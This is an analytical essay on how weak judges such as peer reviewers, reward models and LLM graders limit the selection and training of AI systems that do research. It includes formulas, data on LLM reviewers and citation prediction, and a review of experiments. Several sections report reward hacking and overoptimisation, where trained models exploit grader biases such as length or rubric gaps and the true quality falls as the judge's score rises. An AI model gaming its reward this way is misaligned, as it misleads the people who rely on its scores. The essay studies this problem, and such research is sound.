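Three SCORE teams built AI systems to predict the human experts' assessments of replicability. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems modestly matched the spread of those assessments but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. This is direct evidence that a machine can imitate human judgements to some extent without acquiring their accuracy. It isn't evidence about today's language models, because SCORE began in 2019 and these systems used other methods, such as markets in which all the traders were bots. Chakravorti (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* that adding people to such markets mostly maintained or improved their forecasts.

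In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a public contest for automated forecasters. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, while forecasting 0.5 for every claim gives a score of 0.25.

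| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth of forecasts | | 33% | 29% |

After the first round, the organisers released its outcomes for the teams to train on. This extra data may explain the improvement in the second round, but seven of that round's teams were new and the claims had changed. In the third round the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and the forecasts were too optimistic. Teams had trained on data in which slightly more than half the claims replicated, but only 46% of the new ones did. The table also overstates how well the teams did, because the organisers counted only each team's best model, which they picked after seeing the results.

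The Center for Open Science wants models to achieve Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before it considers them a workable answer to the shortage of reviewers. If forecasts are well calibrated and half the claims replicate, the Brier score is 0.25 × (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A score of 0.20 therefore requires a correlation of 0.45, about what the human forecasters' AUC implied.

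Language models have looked much better at predicting the results of experiments, although those results may have been in their training data. To test for this, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) included unpublished studies in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and at 0.90 for the unpublished studies. GPT-4 couldn't have seen those studies in training, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. But language models may be unusually well suited to predicting how people answer surveys, since their training text contains so many opinions.

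In *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed models and experts two versions of a recent neuroscience abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models averaged 81% correct and the experts 63%. The researchers also checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

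*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could pick which of two competing AI methods had performed better on benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on earlier results and could look up related papers was right 77% of the time on methods from papers published after its training data ended. Strong models without this training did no better than chance. On a set of language-processing ideas, the trained system scored 64% and human experts 49%. It also scored 64% on unpublished ideas, which are a stricter control for leaked answers and perhaps a better guide to how it would perform on new AI-generated hypotheses.

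The neuroscience test and most of the AI test treat the published result as the correct answer. If a paper reports a false positive, a model that predicts it is scored as correct. Such a model could become very good at predicting what journals print without getting much better at predicting which findings will replicate. To separate the two abilities, a developer would need to test the model on studies where the published result and the replication disagree.

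## How a weak judge limits selection and training

Most of the human judgements described so far correlate with later outcomes at somewhere between 0 and 0.5. How much a developer gains from such a judge depends on how they use it. In the simplest case, an AI system writes *n* papers, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *r*, the chosen paper's expected outcome is

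*r* × *e*ₙ,

where *e*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from the bell curve.

This is because each paper's outcome equals *r* times its score plus a remainder that is unrelated to the scores. The highest of the *n* scores is *e*ₙ on average, so the first part contributes an average of *r* × *e*ₙ to the selected paper's outcome. Selecting by score doesn't change the remainder's average, which is zero.

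| Correlation | Right on random pairs | Gain from 10 papers | Gain from 100 | Gain from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The gains are in standard deviations of the outcome. Plant and animal breeders use the same relation, known as the breeder's equation, to predict how fast a herd or crop will improve. In this equation, the response to selection is intensity times accuracy times spread (University of Washington lecture notes, 2023).

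*Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026) proves that a judge with a correlation of 0.2 gets a fifth of the gain that a perfect judge would, however many papers there are to choose from. Generating more papers helps make up for a poor judge, but only slowly. To match what a perfect judge gets from ten papers, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 570, and one with a correlation of 0.25 needs more than a billion.

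These figures depend on the bell curves. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested the formula on short computer programs, which they could run to measure how good each one was. One judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with the true results, but its choice from 4,096 programs achieved only 32% of what the best program would have. Its highest scores were less reliable than its scores overall.

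### Converting accuracy on pairs

Developers often report how often a judge picks the better of two outputs. For bell curves and random pairs, this accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π,

with the angle in radians. The second column of the table comes from this formula, and a developer can run it backwards to turn an accuracy into a correlation.

Converting an agreement rate to a correlation gives too high a result if the pairs are chosen because their outcomes differ a lot. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.2 and sees only pairs whose outcomes are three standard deviations apart. It will be right about 67% of the time, which the formula would convert to a correlation of 0.5. Si and colleagues compared the top and bottom quarters, so the agreement rates they reported for ideas and conference papers have this problem.

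AI agents that do machine learning tasks write many candidate programs, and running one can take hours. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 pairs of programs that other researchers had already run, so it learnt from outcomes instead of opinions. On other pairs from the same 26 tasks, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. By our conversion, a judge with 61.5% accuracy would have to choose from 907 candidates to do as well as a judge with 79.4% accuracy choosing from eight.

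The data left out near-ties, so the converted correlations are probably somewhat too high. The trained judge was also less accurate on new programs, mostly from tasks it had not seen, and got about 70% of those comparisons right.

When the trained judge replaced most of the test runs, three agents finished four to seven times faster with about the same scores or better. A faster judge with 56% accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, lowered all three agents' scores. This is consistent with the formula, under which any positive correlation beats a random choice, because the weak judge replaced more accurate methods. Two of the agents had previously chosen programs by running them, and the third had used a better judge.

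### Noise and bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a model judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise is error that varies unpredictably from one output to the next. Bias is error the judge repeats every time, such as giving extra points for length. The correlation between a judge's scores and outcomes doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. Suppose two judges both have a correlation of 0.5, but one's errors are all noise and the other's are all bias. Averaging nine independent verdicts on each paper would raise the first judge's correlation to 0.87 but leave the second's at 0.5.

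Training averages out noise too, even if the judge scores each output only once. If random errors fall equally on good and bad outputs, they push the model in no particular direction and mostly cancel over thousands of adjustments. A bias towards length doesn't cancel, because it pushes the model towards longer outputs every time.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports the first half of this. Researchers deliberately corrupted the reward used to train a model to write programs. With 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, the model's best average test score was 0.892, and with 30% wrong it was 0.869. With 50% wrong, the reward was random, but the score still reached 0.781. The model evidently needed little help from the reward to get that far, so 0.781 is the fair baseline. Measured from there, the model trained with 30% errors gained about four-fifths as much as the one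 trained with 5%. Each figure is the best of many checkpoints, nearly all from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Noise does more damage when a developer uses the judge to pick one output. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a test in which a small model wrote 32 answers to each school maths problem and a checker chose one.

| Checker | Chosen answer correct |
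|---|---|
| No errors | 77% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53% |
| 30% flipped | 29% |
| 50% flipped | 21% |
| Checks only the format | 21% |

A random answer was right 21% of the time. Errors in 10% of verdicts can do this much harm when few answers are right. If 3 of the 32 answers are right, the checker will accept about 2.7 of them and about 2.9 of the 29 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. The checker that looked at format measured a real property of the answers, but one that had little to do with whether they were correct.

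### One judge, used many times

A researcher might receive a dozen reviews in a year, all from different people. Even if reviewers slightly preferred papers with a certain phrase in the abstract, the researcher would never notice. If the phrase raised scores by 0.05 standard deviations, detecting the effect clearly would take about 14,000 scores, half of them for papers with the phrase.

Reinforcement learning can easily supply that many. In one experiment described below, a model answered 12,519 medical prompts five times each, and the same judge graded every answer. The training algorithm makes the phrase a little more common each time it earns extra reward, even if nobody has noticed the judge's preference for it. The algorithm can exploit hundreds of other small preferences at the same time. Human reviewers have such preferences too, but across thousands of reviewers many of these preferences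 differ and partly cancel out, and no author gets enough feedback to exploit them all.

Using several model judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 between nine models' errors, so the panel was worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 independent judges. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

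Other panels gave similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth 2.6, though correlations were lower between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). None of these panels judged research papers. Human reviewers' errors are also correlated to some extent, and these experiments didn't test whether models' errors are more correlated than humans'.

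Collecting more scores can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this with two hypothetical cases that produce identical scores, one where higher-scoring outputs are better and one where they are worse. The scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so evaluators have to check some real outcomes. They can check high-scoring outputs more often, as long as every output has some chance of being checked.

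### Why more training can make things worse

In practice, choosing from more candidates can lower the expected outcome, although under the selection formula it never does when *r* is positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

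The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For choosing the best of *n* answers, the gold score was

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it was

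*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, so a developer who goes twice as far as the peak loses the entire gain. The KL divergence for the best of *n* grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so *d* is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the developer could optimise against them further before the gold score began to fall.

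Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike any in the judge's training data. Longer answers may be better in that data, for instance, so the judge learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length has stopped helping. The correlation a developer measured before training no longer applies, because training has changed the outputs. Gao and colleagues also show that noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the judge's score is the true quality plus independent bell-curve noise, the true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly than the score itself.

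*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the highest gain a developer could reach grew with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √log *M* by only 40%.

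Rubrics don't solve the problem of a weak judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions and had another model grade each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the grades. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria for answers the model gave before training.

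The weaker grader's grades became less trustworthy as training went on. Early in the medical run, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria the grader had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

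The stronger grader still couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The judges without the rubric were also language models, so their preference doesn't prove that the trained model's answers were worse. But language models often favour longer answers, which would have helped the trained model, so bias is a less likely explanation for the result.

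*RubricArmor* (2026) reviews remedies that include averaging several reward models, dropping some criteria at random at each training step, and repairing faulty rubrics before training. These may reduce exploitation of a particular judge or rubric, but they can't show whether the criteria are related to a paper's later importance.

All these experiments use another model's opinion as the standard of comparison. A research judge trained on human reviews could match those reviews perfectly and still repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and neither a larger judge nor more reviews would correct them.

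### When a few papers matter most

The gains so far are measured in standard deviations, which makes a weak judge look better than it is if a few papers account for much of the value. Suppose log citations follow a bell curve and an increase of half a standard deviation doubles a paper's citations, as it roughly does in machine learning. The next table shows the average number of citations for the top-scored paper out of 100, compared with an average paper.

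| Correlation with log citations | Citations, relative to average | Share of a perfect judge's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 26% |
| 1 | 15 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the judge gets half the possible gain in log citations but only about a quarter of the possible gain in raw citations. Most of a perfect judge's advantage comes from the rare papers with very high citation counts, which a weak judge usually misses. At the correlation of 0.25 that fits the NeurIPS papers, the paper the judge ranks first out of 100 is the most cited one only about 4% of the time.

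The same judge puts the most cited paper in its top ten about 25% of the time, so a weak judge should be much more useful to a developer who can test ten ideas than to one who tests only the top-ranked idea.

A pass-or-fail judge is similarly limited when successes are rare. Suppose one idea in 100 is important, and the judge accepts 90% of the important ideas and 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the ideas it accepts will be important, no matter how many the system generates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes the general pattern. With few candidates, an imperfect judge does almost as well as one that never accepts a bad candidate but sometimes rejects good ones. Its results stop improving once there are many candidates. The paper also warns that repeated verdicts on the same candidate aren't independent, so asking the judge again may not help much.

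The judge's errors can be heavy-tailed too, which is worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied training with a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are with a bell curve, the penalty works and true quality can keep improving. If very large errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from mistakes, and a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming any more useful. The reward models they tested seemed to have the safer kind of error, but they warn that future ones may not.

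An AI system that tries many versions of a paper is more likely to find such mistakes. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) considers changes that usually add little to a review score but occasionally add a lot. If the chance of a gain larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*³, trying 1,000 changes instead of 10 makes the typical best gain almost five times as large, compared with about twice as large if gains follow a bell curve.

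### Does a weak reward still point the right way?

One objection is that a weak but unbiased judge still rewards better research more on average, and a developer can collect as many verdicts as necessary. A judge with a correlation of *r* needs about 1/*r*² times as many verdicts as a perfect judge to detect the same difference in quality. That is 25 times as many when *r* is 0.2 and 400 times as many when it is 0.05, which may be practical if a model can read a paper in minutes.

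Repeated selection can also turn small gains into large ones. Suppose a judge with a correlation of 0.2 keeps the best-scored tenth of the papers in each round, and the next round's papers start at the average quality of those kept. The University of Washington's table gives a selection intensity of 1.755 for this, so each round adds 0.35 standard deviations. Ten rounds add 3.5, more than a perfect judge gains by choosing once from 1,000 papers. But this assumes that the papers stay as varied and the judge stays as accurate. The results on overoptimisation cast doubt on the second assumption.

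The objection holds when errors are random. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy comparisons, a third of which disagreed with the gold model, and the highest gain still followed roughly the same law. But these errors were random by design and were most common when the two answers were nearly equal.

Real judges' errors are more systematic. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that language-model judges tend to give credit to wrong solutions, while simple rule-based checkers reject correct ones written in an unexpected form.

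Disagreement between reviewers seems to account for less than half of the weakness of review scores as a predictor of citations. The two NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, so removing the noise from this disagreement would raise a correlation of 0.25 with citations to only 0.25 / √0.55, or about 0.34. The rest could come from luck in citations that no reviewer could foresee, which wouldn't mislead a model in training. Reviewers may also share tastes that have nothing to do with impact, and a model could learn to satisfy those. The NeurIPS data can't separate these two explanations, so a developer can't assume that a reward based on review scores is unbiased.

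### The success of human science

A second objection is that human science has made enormous progress even though peer review is a weak judge. If researchers can discover so much while their careers depend on noisy reviews, perhaps AI systems can too.

Science makes progress even though peer review is weak, but other parts of the system may explain much of that progress. There are very many researchers, and a rejected paper can go to another journal with different reviewers. Most of the rejected NeurIPS papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced had been published elsewhere. Researchers also care about things other than acceptance, such as whether their experiments work, and they can keep pursuing an idea that reviewers dislike.

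Later experiments correct some of the mistakes, because researchers who try to build on a wrong result will often fail. Reddy M and Karmakar describe science as accepting claims because others can check them, not because an authority approves. That description is too favourable to fields where half the findings fail to replicate and papers keep most of their citations after a failed replication. Psychology's false positives also suggest that researchers can optimise for publication at the expense of truth, even with varied reviewers and slow feedback.

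An AI system trained against one fixed judge has a large sample but no variety of opinion and no correction from real results. In a small experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model to write programs against a fixed learned judge. The judge's score rose while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. In another run, they regularly updated the judge with real results for 10% of the programs, and the final real reward was six times as high as with the fixed judge. Updating the judge the same amount with a language model's opinions worked less well, so the benefit came at least partly from the real results.

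In Gao and colleagues' formula, retraining the judge on fresh labels *k* times at equal intervals also raises the final gold score, by β*d* log *k* if α and β stay the same. Retraining reduces the harm from unfamiliar outputs but not the loss from ordinary noise.

For a research hypothesis, real results may arrive so slowly that the model goes through many rounds of training against the uncorrected judge first.

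## Tests of model reviewers against human scores and later outcomes

The harm this does depends partly on how accurate the judge is to begin with. Researchers can measure that accuracy without training another model on the judge's verdicts. They give the judge papers that people have already reviewed, then compare its scores with the reviewers' scores or with later citations.

Huang and Zhou tried five ways of having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The model read only the titles and abstracts. The table gives rank correlations, which compare the order of the papers rather than the scores themselves.

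| Method | What the model does | Correlation with human scores | Average points above human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Scores each paper from 1 to 10 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Elo | Picks the better of two papers, about ten times per paper; a chess-rating formula turns the results into scores | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| Group | Scores five papers together | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Anchor | Scores each paper after reading three similar ones with their human scores | 0.37 | 2.5 |
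| Swiss | Picks the better of two papers with similar records, over eight rounds | 0.08 | 0.0 |

The model mattered at least as much as the method. The best result from any method was 0.14 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.34 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

### Score inflation

Direct scoring ranked the papers as well as any other method, but its accept-or-reject decisions were very poor. Human reviewers gave 60% of the papers an average score below 6, the cut-off for acceptance in this test, but the model scored only 4.3% of those papers below 6. Its decisions matched the reviewers' on 42% of all papers, while rejecting every paper would have matched on 60%.

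All three human reviewers gave one of these papers a 1. GPT-4o-mini gave it a 7, and its review described the paper as "a novel approach." The model gave the paper a 7 again when also given three similar papers whose human scores averaged 3.7.

A developer can correct inflated scores by raising the cut-off for acceptance. Huang and Zhou did this for the 8,655 ICLR submissions that hadn't been withdrawn, choosing a cut-off at which direct scoring rejected about as many papers as the reviewers had. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement and is 0 at chance level, rose from 0.004 to 0.11, above Elo's 0.08. Elo had looked less inflated partly because the experimenters stretched its ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10. Even with the new cut-off, direct scoring matched the reviewers on only 57.7% of papers, slightly fewer than the 59.5% it would have matched by rejecting every paper.

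Moving the cut-off doesn't help a developer who wants the single best paper. Direct scoring put 97% of the 232 papers between 6 and 8, and 87 of them shared the top score. Among those 87 papers, 61% had a human average of at least 6, compared with 40% of the whole sample. The top score was therefore somewhat informative, but it gave no basis for choosing among the 87. Averaging several runs breaks some ties and removes some noise. With five runs, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

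Models other than GPT-4o-mini also inflate scores. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open-weight models score full papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and several smaller conferences. The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average for papers that reviewers had scored 3 or lower, and by a point or less for papers scored 7 or higher. Giving every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern.

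Akella and colleagues report that the models inflated scores by 3 to 5 points. That is probably too high as an average, because the models' average error in either direction was 2.1 to 3.4 points, and average inflation can't exceed average error. The models usually rated their confidence at 8 or 9 out of 10, whether their errors were large or small.

In a follow-up test, Akella and colleagues reduced the problem by telling gpt-oss-120b that only about 5% of papers deserve an 8 or more, and by letting it reason for longer. Its average error fell from 1.9 points to 1.1. This improved the overall level of the scores, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at telling which of two papers reviewers would prefer.

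### How an evenly spread sample raises correlations

The correlation of 0.42 also overstates how well the model would do on ordinary submissions, because human scores varied more in the sample. Huang and Zhou chose 30 papers from each score band between 2 and 8, and every paper they could find at the extremes. Ordinary ICLR submissions cluster in the middle, with 61% scoring at least 5 but less than 7. The standard deviation of human scores was 2.16 in the sample and 1.16 among all submissions.

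The wider spread of scores raises the correlation, the reverse of range restriction, because a 2 is easier to tell from an 8 than a 5 is from a 6. When Huang and Zhou ran direct scoring on all 11,513 submissions that had scores, the correlation fell to 0.204.

The same formula applies. Here *r* is 0.204 and *u* is 2.16 / 1.16, or 1.86, so the expected correlation in the evenly spread sample is

(0.204 × 1.86) / √(1 − 0.042 + 0.042 × 3.47) = 0.380 / 1.050 = 0.36.

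The wider spread of scores therefore explains most of the difference between 0.20 and 0.42, and with 232 papers the rest could be chance.

One human reviewer's score correlated at 0.445 with the average score from the paper's other reviewers. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was less than half that, and a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.81. The best model that Akella and colleagues tested on abstracts reached 0.15 across 26,391 papers. Untrained models of this generation therefore imitated reviewers' scores poorly, but these results don't show whether they could predict later outcomes.

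### Predicting citations without special training

Huang and Zhou collected about 17 months of citations for 126 of the 232 papers in their study. Human scores predicted citations best, with a rank correlation of 0.568, and Group scoring came next at 0.380.

The choice of papers favours the human scores in this comparison. The experimenters chose papers to spread out the human scores, and this spreads out the model's scores only to the extent that the two agree. We can estimate what the correlations would be among ordinary submissions. Let *h* be the correlation between human scores and citations in the sample, *c* the correlation between the model's scores and citations, and *m* the correlation between the two sets of scores. The model's correlation with citations among ordinary submissions is then

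(*c* − *kmh*) / √((1 − *km*²)(1 − *kh*²)),

where *k* is 1 − (1.16 / 2.16)², or 0.71. For Group scoring, *m* is 0.242, which gives

(0.380 − 0.098) / √(0.958 × 0.770) = 0.33.

| Scores | Correlation with citations in the sample | Estimate for ordinary submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Group | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Elo | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Direct | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The reviewers' lead over Group scoring nearly disappears. These estimates are rough, because they assume that the relations are linear and that the 126 papers have the same spread of scores as the full 232. With so few papers, the human figure could be from about 0.25 to 0.44, which puts the 0.25 that fits the NeurIPS data at the bottom of the range. Group scoring's figure may also be high by chance, since it was the best of five methods. It also had an advantage over the other methods because its figure comes from the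 average of three runs, while theirs come from one run each.

Group scores matched the reviewers' scores less closely than Elo or direct scores did, but they predicted citations better. They still correlated with citations at 0.30 after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores. If that result holds up, the model's scores contained information about future citations that the reviewers' scores missed. On the estimates above, the best combination of human and Group scores would correlate with citations at about 0.45, noticeably better than either alone.

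Most methods could separate likely acceptances from likely rejections but could not rank the accepted papers by citations. Among the 74 accepted papers, human scores correlated with citations at 0.43 and Group scores at 0.33, while the other four methods were between −0.08 and 0.10. The human correlation is higher than both the 0.05 at NeurIPS and the 0.17 that Huang and Zhou cite for posters accepted at ICLR 2020. The unusually wide range of scores probably explains part of the difference.

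Incomplete citation data can also distort the comparison. In an earlier version of the analysis, human scores correlated with citations at only 0.189, about the same as Elo at 0.201. The database used for that version listed 57% of the papers as uncited. A later search with the same 12-month limit found that only 8% were uncited, and the apparent tie disappeared.

Akella and colleagues found that scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated more strongly with later citations than human reviewers' scores did. The correlation with C5, the number of citations a paper receives in the five years after publication, was 0.21 for the model and 0.14 for the reviewers.

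The sample puts the human scores at a disadvantage because it leaves out papers with low scores and few citations, which are the weak papers that reviewers correctly rejected. It includes only highly cited papers with high scores, highly cited papers with low scores, and less cited papers with high scores.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose reviewers give high scores to 200 papers, of which 125 become highly cited, and low scores to another 200, of which 75 do. The scores are clearly useful, since high-scoring papers are more likely to be highly cited. Now remove the 125 papers with low scores and few citations. All the remaining low-scoring papers are highly cited, compared with 62.5% of the high-scoring ones, so high scores seem to predict fewer citations. The real effect was evidently smaller, because the correlation for human scores stayed positive. The same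 omission would lower the correlation much less for a model whose scores barely agree with the reviewers'.

The gap may also be due to chance. The 0.21 is the best result from several models, and a later test on the same collection evaluated gpt-oss-120b on only 339 papers. If the citation comparison was about that size, a difference of 0.07 would be weak evidence of a real gap. The model's lead was also small in predicting whether a paper reached the top 1% of its field (AUC 0.600, against 0.573 for the reviewers). This outcome compares papers within a field, so it removes some of the advantage of recognising a popular subject.

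A paper is "disruptive" if later authors tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. Disruption correlated at −0.21 with scores from gpt-oss-120b and at −0.09 with human scores, so the model seemed more conservative than the reviewers.

### Outcomes the model may have seen already

The training data for a 2025 model probably includes papers that cite a successful paper from 2018, as well as tutorials about it and code based on it. If someone asks the model to review the 2018 paper, its score may partly reflect this later material rather than a forecast based on the paper itself. This problem is called training-data leakage. Hiding the authors' names isn't enough to prevent it, because a model may recognise a famous paper from its title.

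Leakage may have affected Akella and colleagues' results. The papers they studied date from 2017 to 2023, the models they used came out later, and they report no test for leakage. Even slight leakage could explain the small lead they found.

Huang and Zhou largely avoid this problem. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, before ICLR reviewers had seen the 2025 submissions or other researchers could have cited most of them. The model also saw no author names. The citation counts weren't adjusted for topic, so favouring popular topics could still have helped the model predict them, but it could have helped the reviewers too.

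Clean tests involve older models, because researchers have to wait for outcomes that appear after a model's training data ends. GPT-4o-mini was two years old by August 2026, when Huang and Zhou collected their citations, and a clean test on five-year citation counts would need a model at least five years old. The most trustworthy results will therefore tend to be about models that developers have already replaced, and newer models may well do better.

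### Training a judge on citations

A developer can also train the judge on outcomes directly. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, started with Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and first trained it to write reviews like those at ICLR and NeurIPS. They then used reinforcement learning on accepted papers with known citation counts. The reward for each score was

10 − 1.8 |*s* − *t*| + *b*.

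Here *s* is the model's score from 1 to 10, and *t* is the target, which is the paper's citation count divided by five, capped at 10. The bonus *b* is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model scores it at least 7, and 0 otherwise. For a paper with 30 citations, the target is 6, so a score of 8 gives 10 − 3.6 = 6.4.

The main test used papers that one conference had rejected and another venue later published. The table gives rank correlations with citations.

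| Papers | Human reviewers | Model trained on reviews | Model also trained on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most cited rejected papers | 0.492 | 0.681 | 0.776 |
| All 2,365 rejected papers | – | – | 0.612 |
| 1,000 most cited accepted papers | 0.18 | 0.289 | 0.427 |
| Validation papers | – | 0.279 | 0.461 |

A correlation of 0.776 would be remarkable for a judge that reads a title and abstract. In the computational linguistics data that Church and colleagues collected, a paper's citations in its first year correlated at only 0.64 with its citations six years later. The correlation also rose from 0.612 to 0.776 when Rasool and colleagues kept only the most cited papers, which is odd because narrowing the range of outcomes usually lowers a correlation.

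Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with the reported correlation of 0.492. Reviewers gave the hundred most cited rejected papers an average score of 5.32 and the hundred least cited of the thousand an average of 5.06, with little trend in between. If scores vary by about a point from paper to paper, these averages imply a correlation of about 0.05. If the averages are right, the model's lead is larger than reported, but the discrepancy makes all the paper's numbers harder to trust.

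According to the paper's appendix, the citation training used all 5,567 accepted papers, which would include the 1,000 in the table. A judge would normally do better on papers it had trained on, but this one did much worse on the accepted papers than on the rejected ones.

Rasool and colleagues also report that their model would have rescued 10.2% of the high-impact rejected papers by scoring them at least 7, compared with 1.8% for the reviewers. The model scored the thousand papers 0.97 points higher than the reviewers on average, so some of these rescues may reflect higher scores overall instead of better predictions of impact. A fair comparison would let the model and the reviewers accept the same number of papers. It is also unclear which papers count as high-impact. Rasool and colleagues define them as the top 12% of the 2,365, or about 280 papers, each with at least 120 citations, but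 the second most cited hundred averaged only 47.

The judge may have learnt to recognise popular topics. The reward did not adjust for field, and the five main examples of rescued papers all concern language models or vision-language models. One is MMBench, a test for vision-language models, which reviewers scored 5.25 and the trained judge scored 7.7. It later gained 1,618 citations. MMBench was submitted to ICLR 2024, and Qwen2 came out later in 2024, so Qwen2's training text could already have included papers that used MMBench.

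Publication date is another possible explanation. Rasool and colleagues say in one place that every citation count covers two years, and in another that the test papers had between one and three years to collect citations. If the time varied, a judge that could infer a paper's age from its subject would appear to predict impact. A simple predictor that used only topic and date would show how well these clues alone predict citations, but Rasool and colleagues leave a comparison with simple citation predictors for later work.

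Training on citations raised the correlation in every comparison. On the validation papers, which were used to choose the training settings, it rose from 0.279 to 0.461. This training probably helps a judge predict citations in AI research, and others, including the developers of SciJudge, have taken the same approach. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain among papers on the same topic and from the same month.

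### Forecasting which idea wins on a benchmark

Scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, are available much sooner than citations. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used Papers with Code, a website that ranked AI methods by these scores. They made 11,488 pairs of methods from the same rankings and removed names, dates and results from the descriptions. They gave the judge the benchmark's goal and the two descriptions, and it predicted which method had scored higher.

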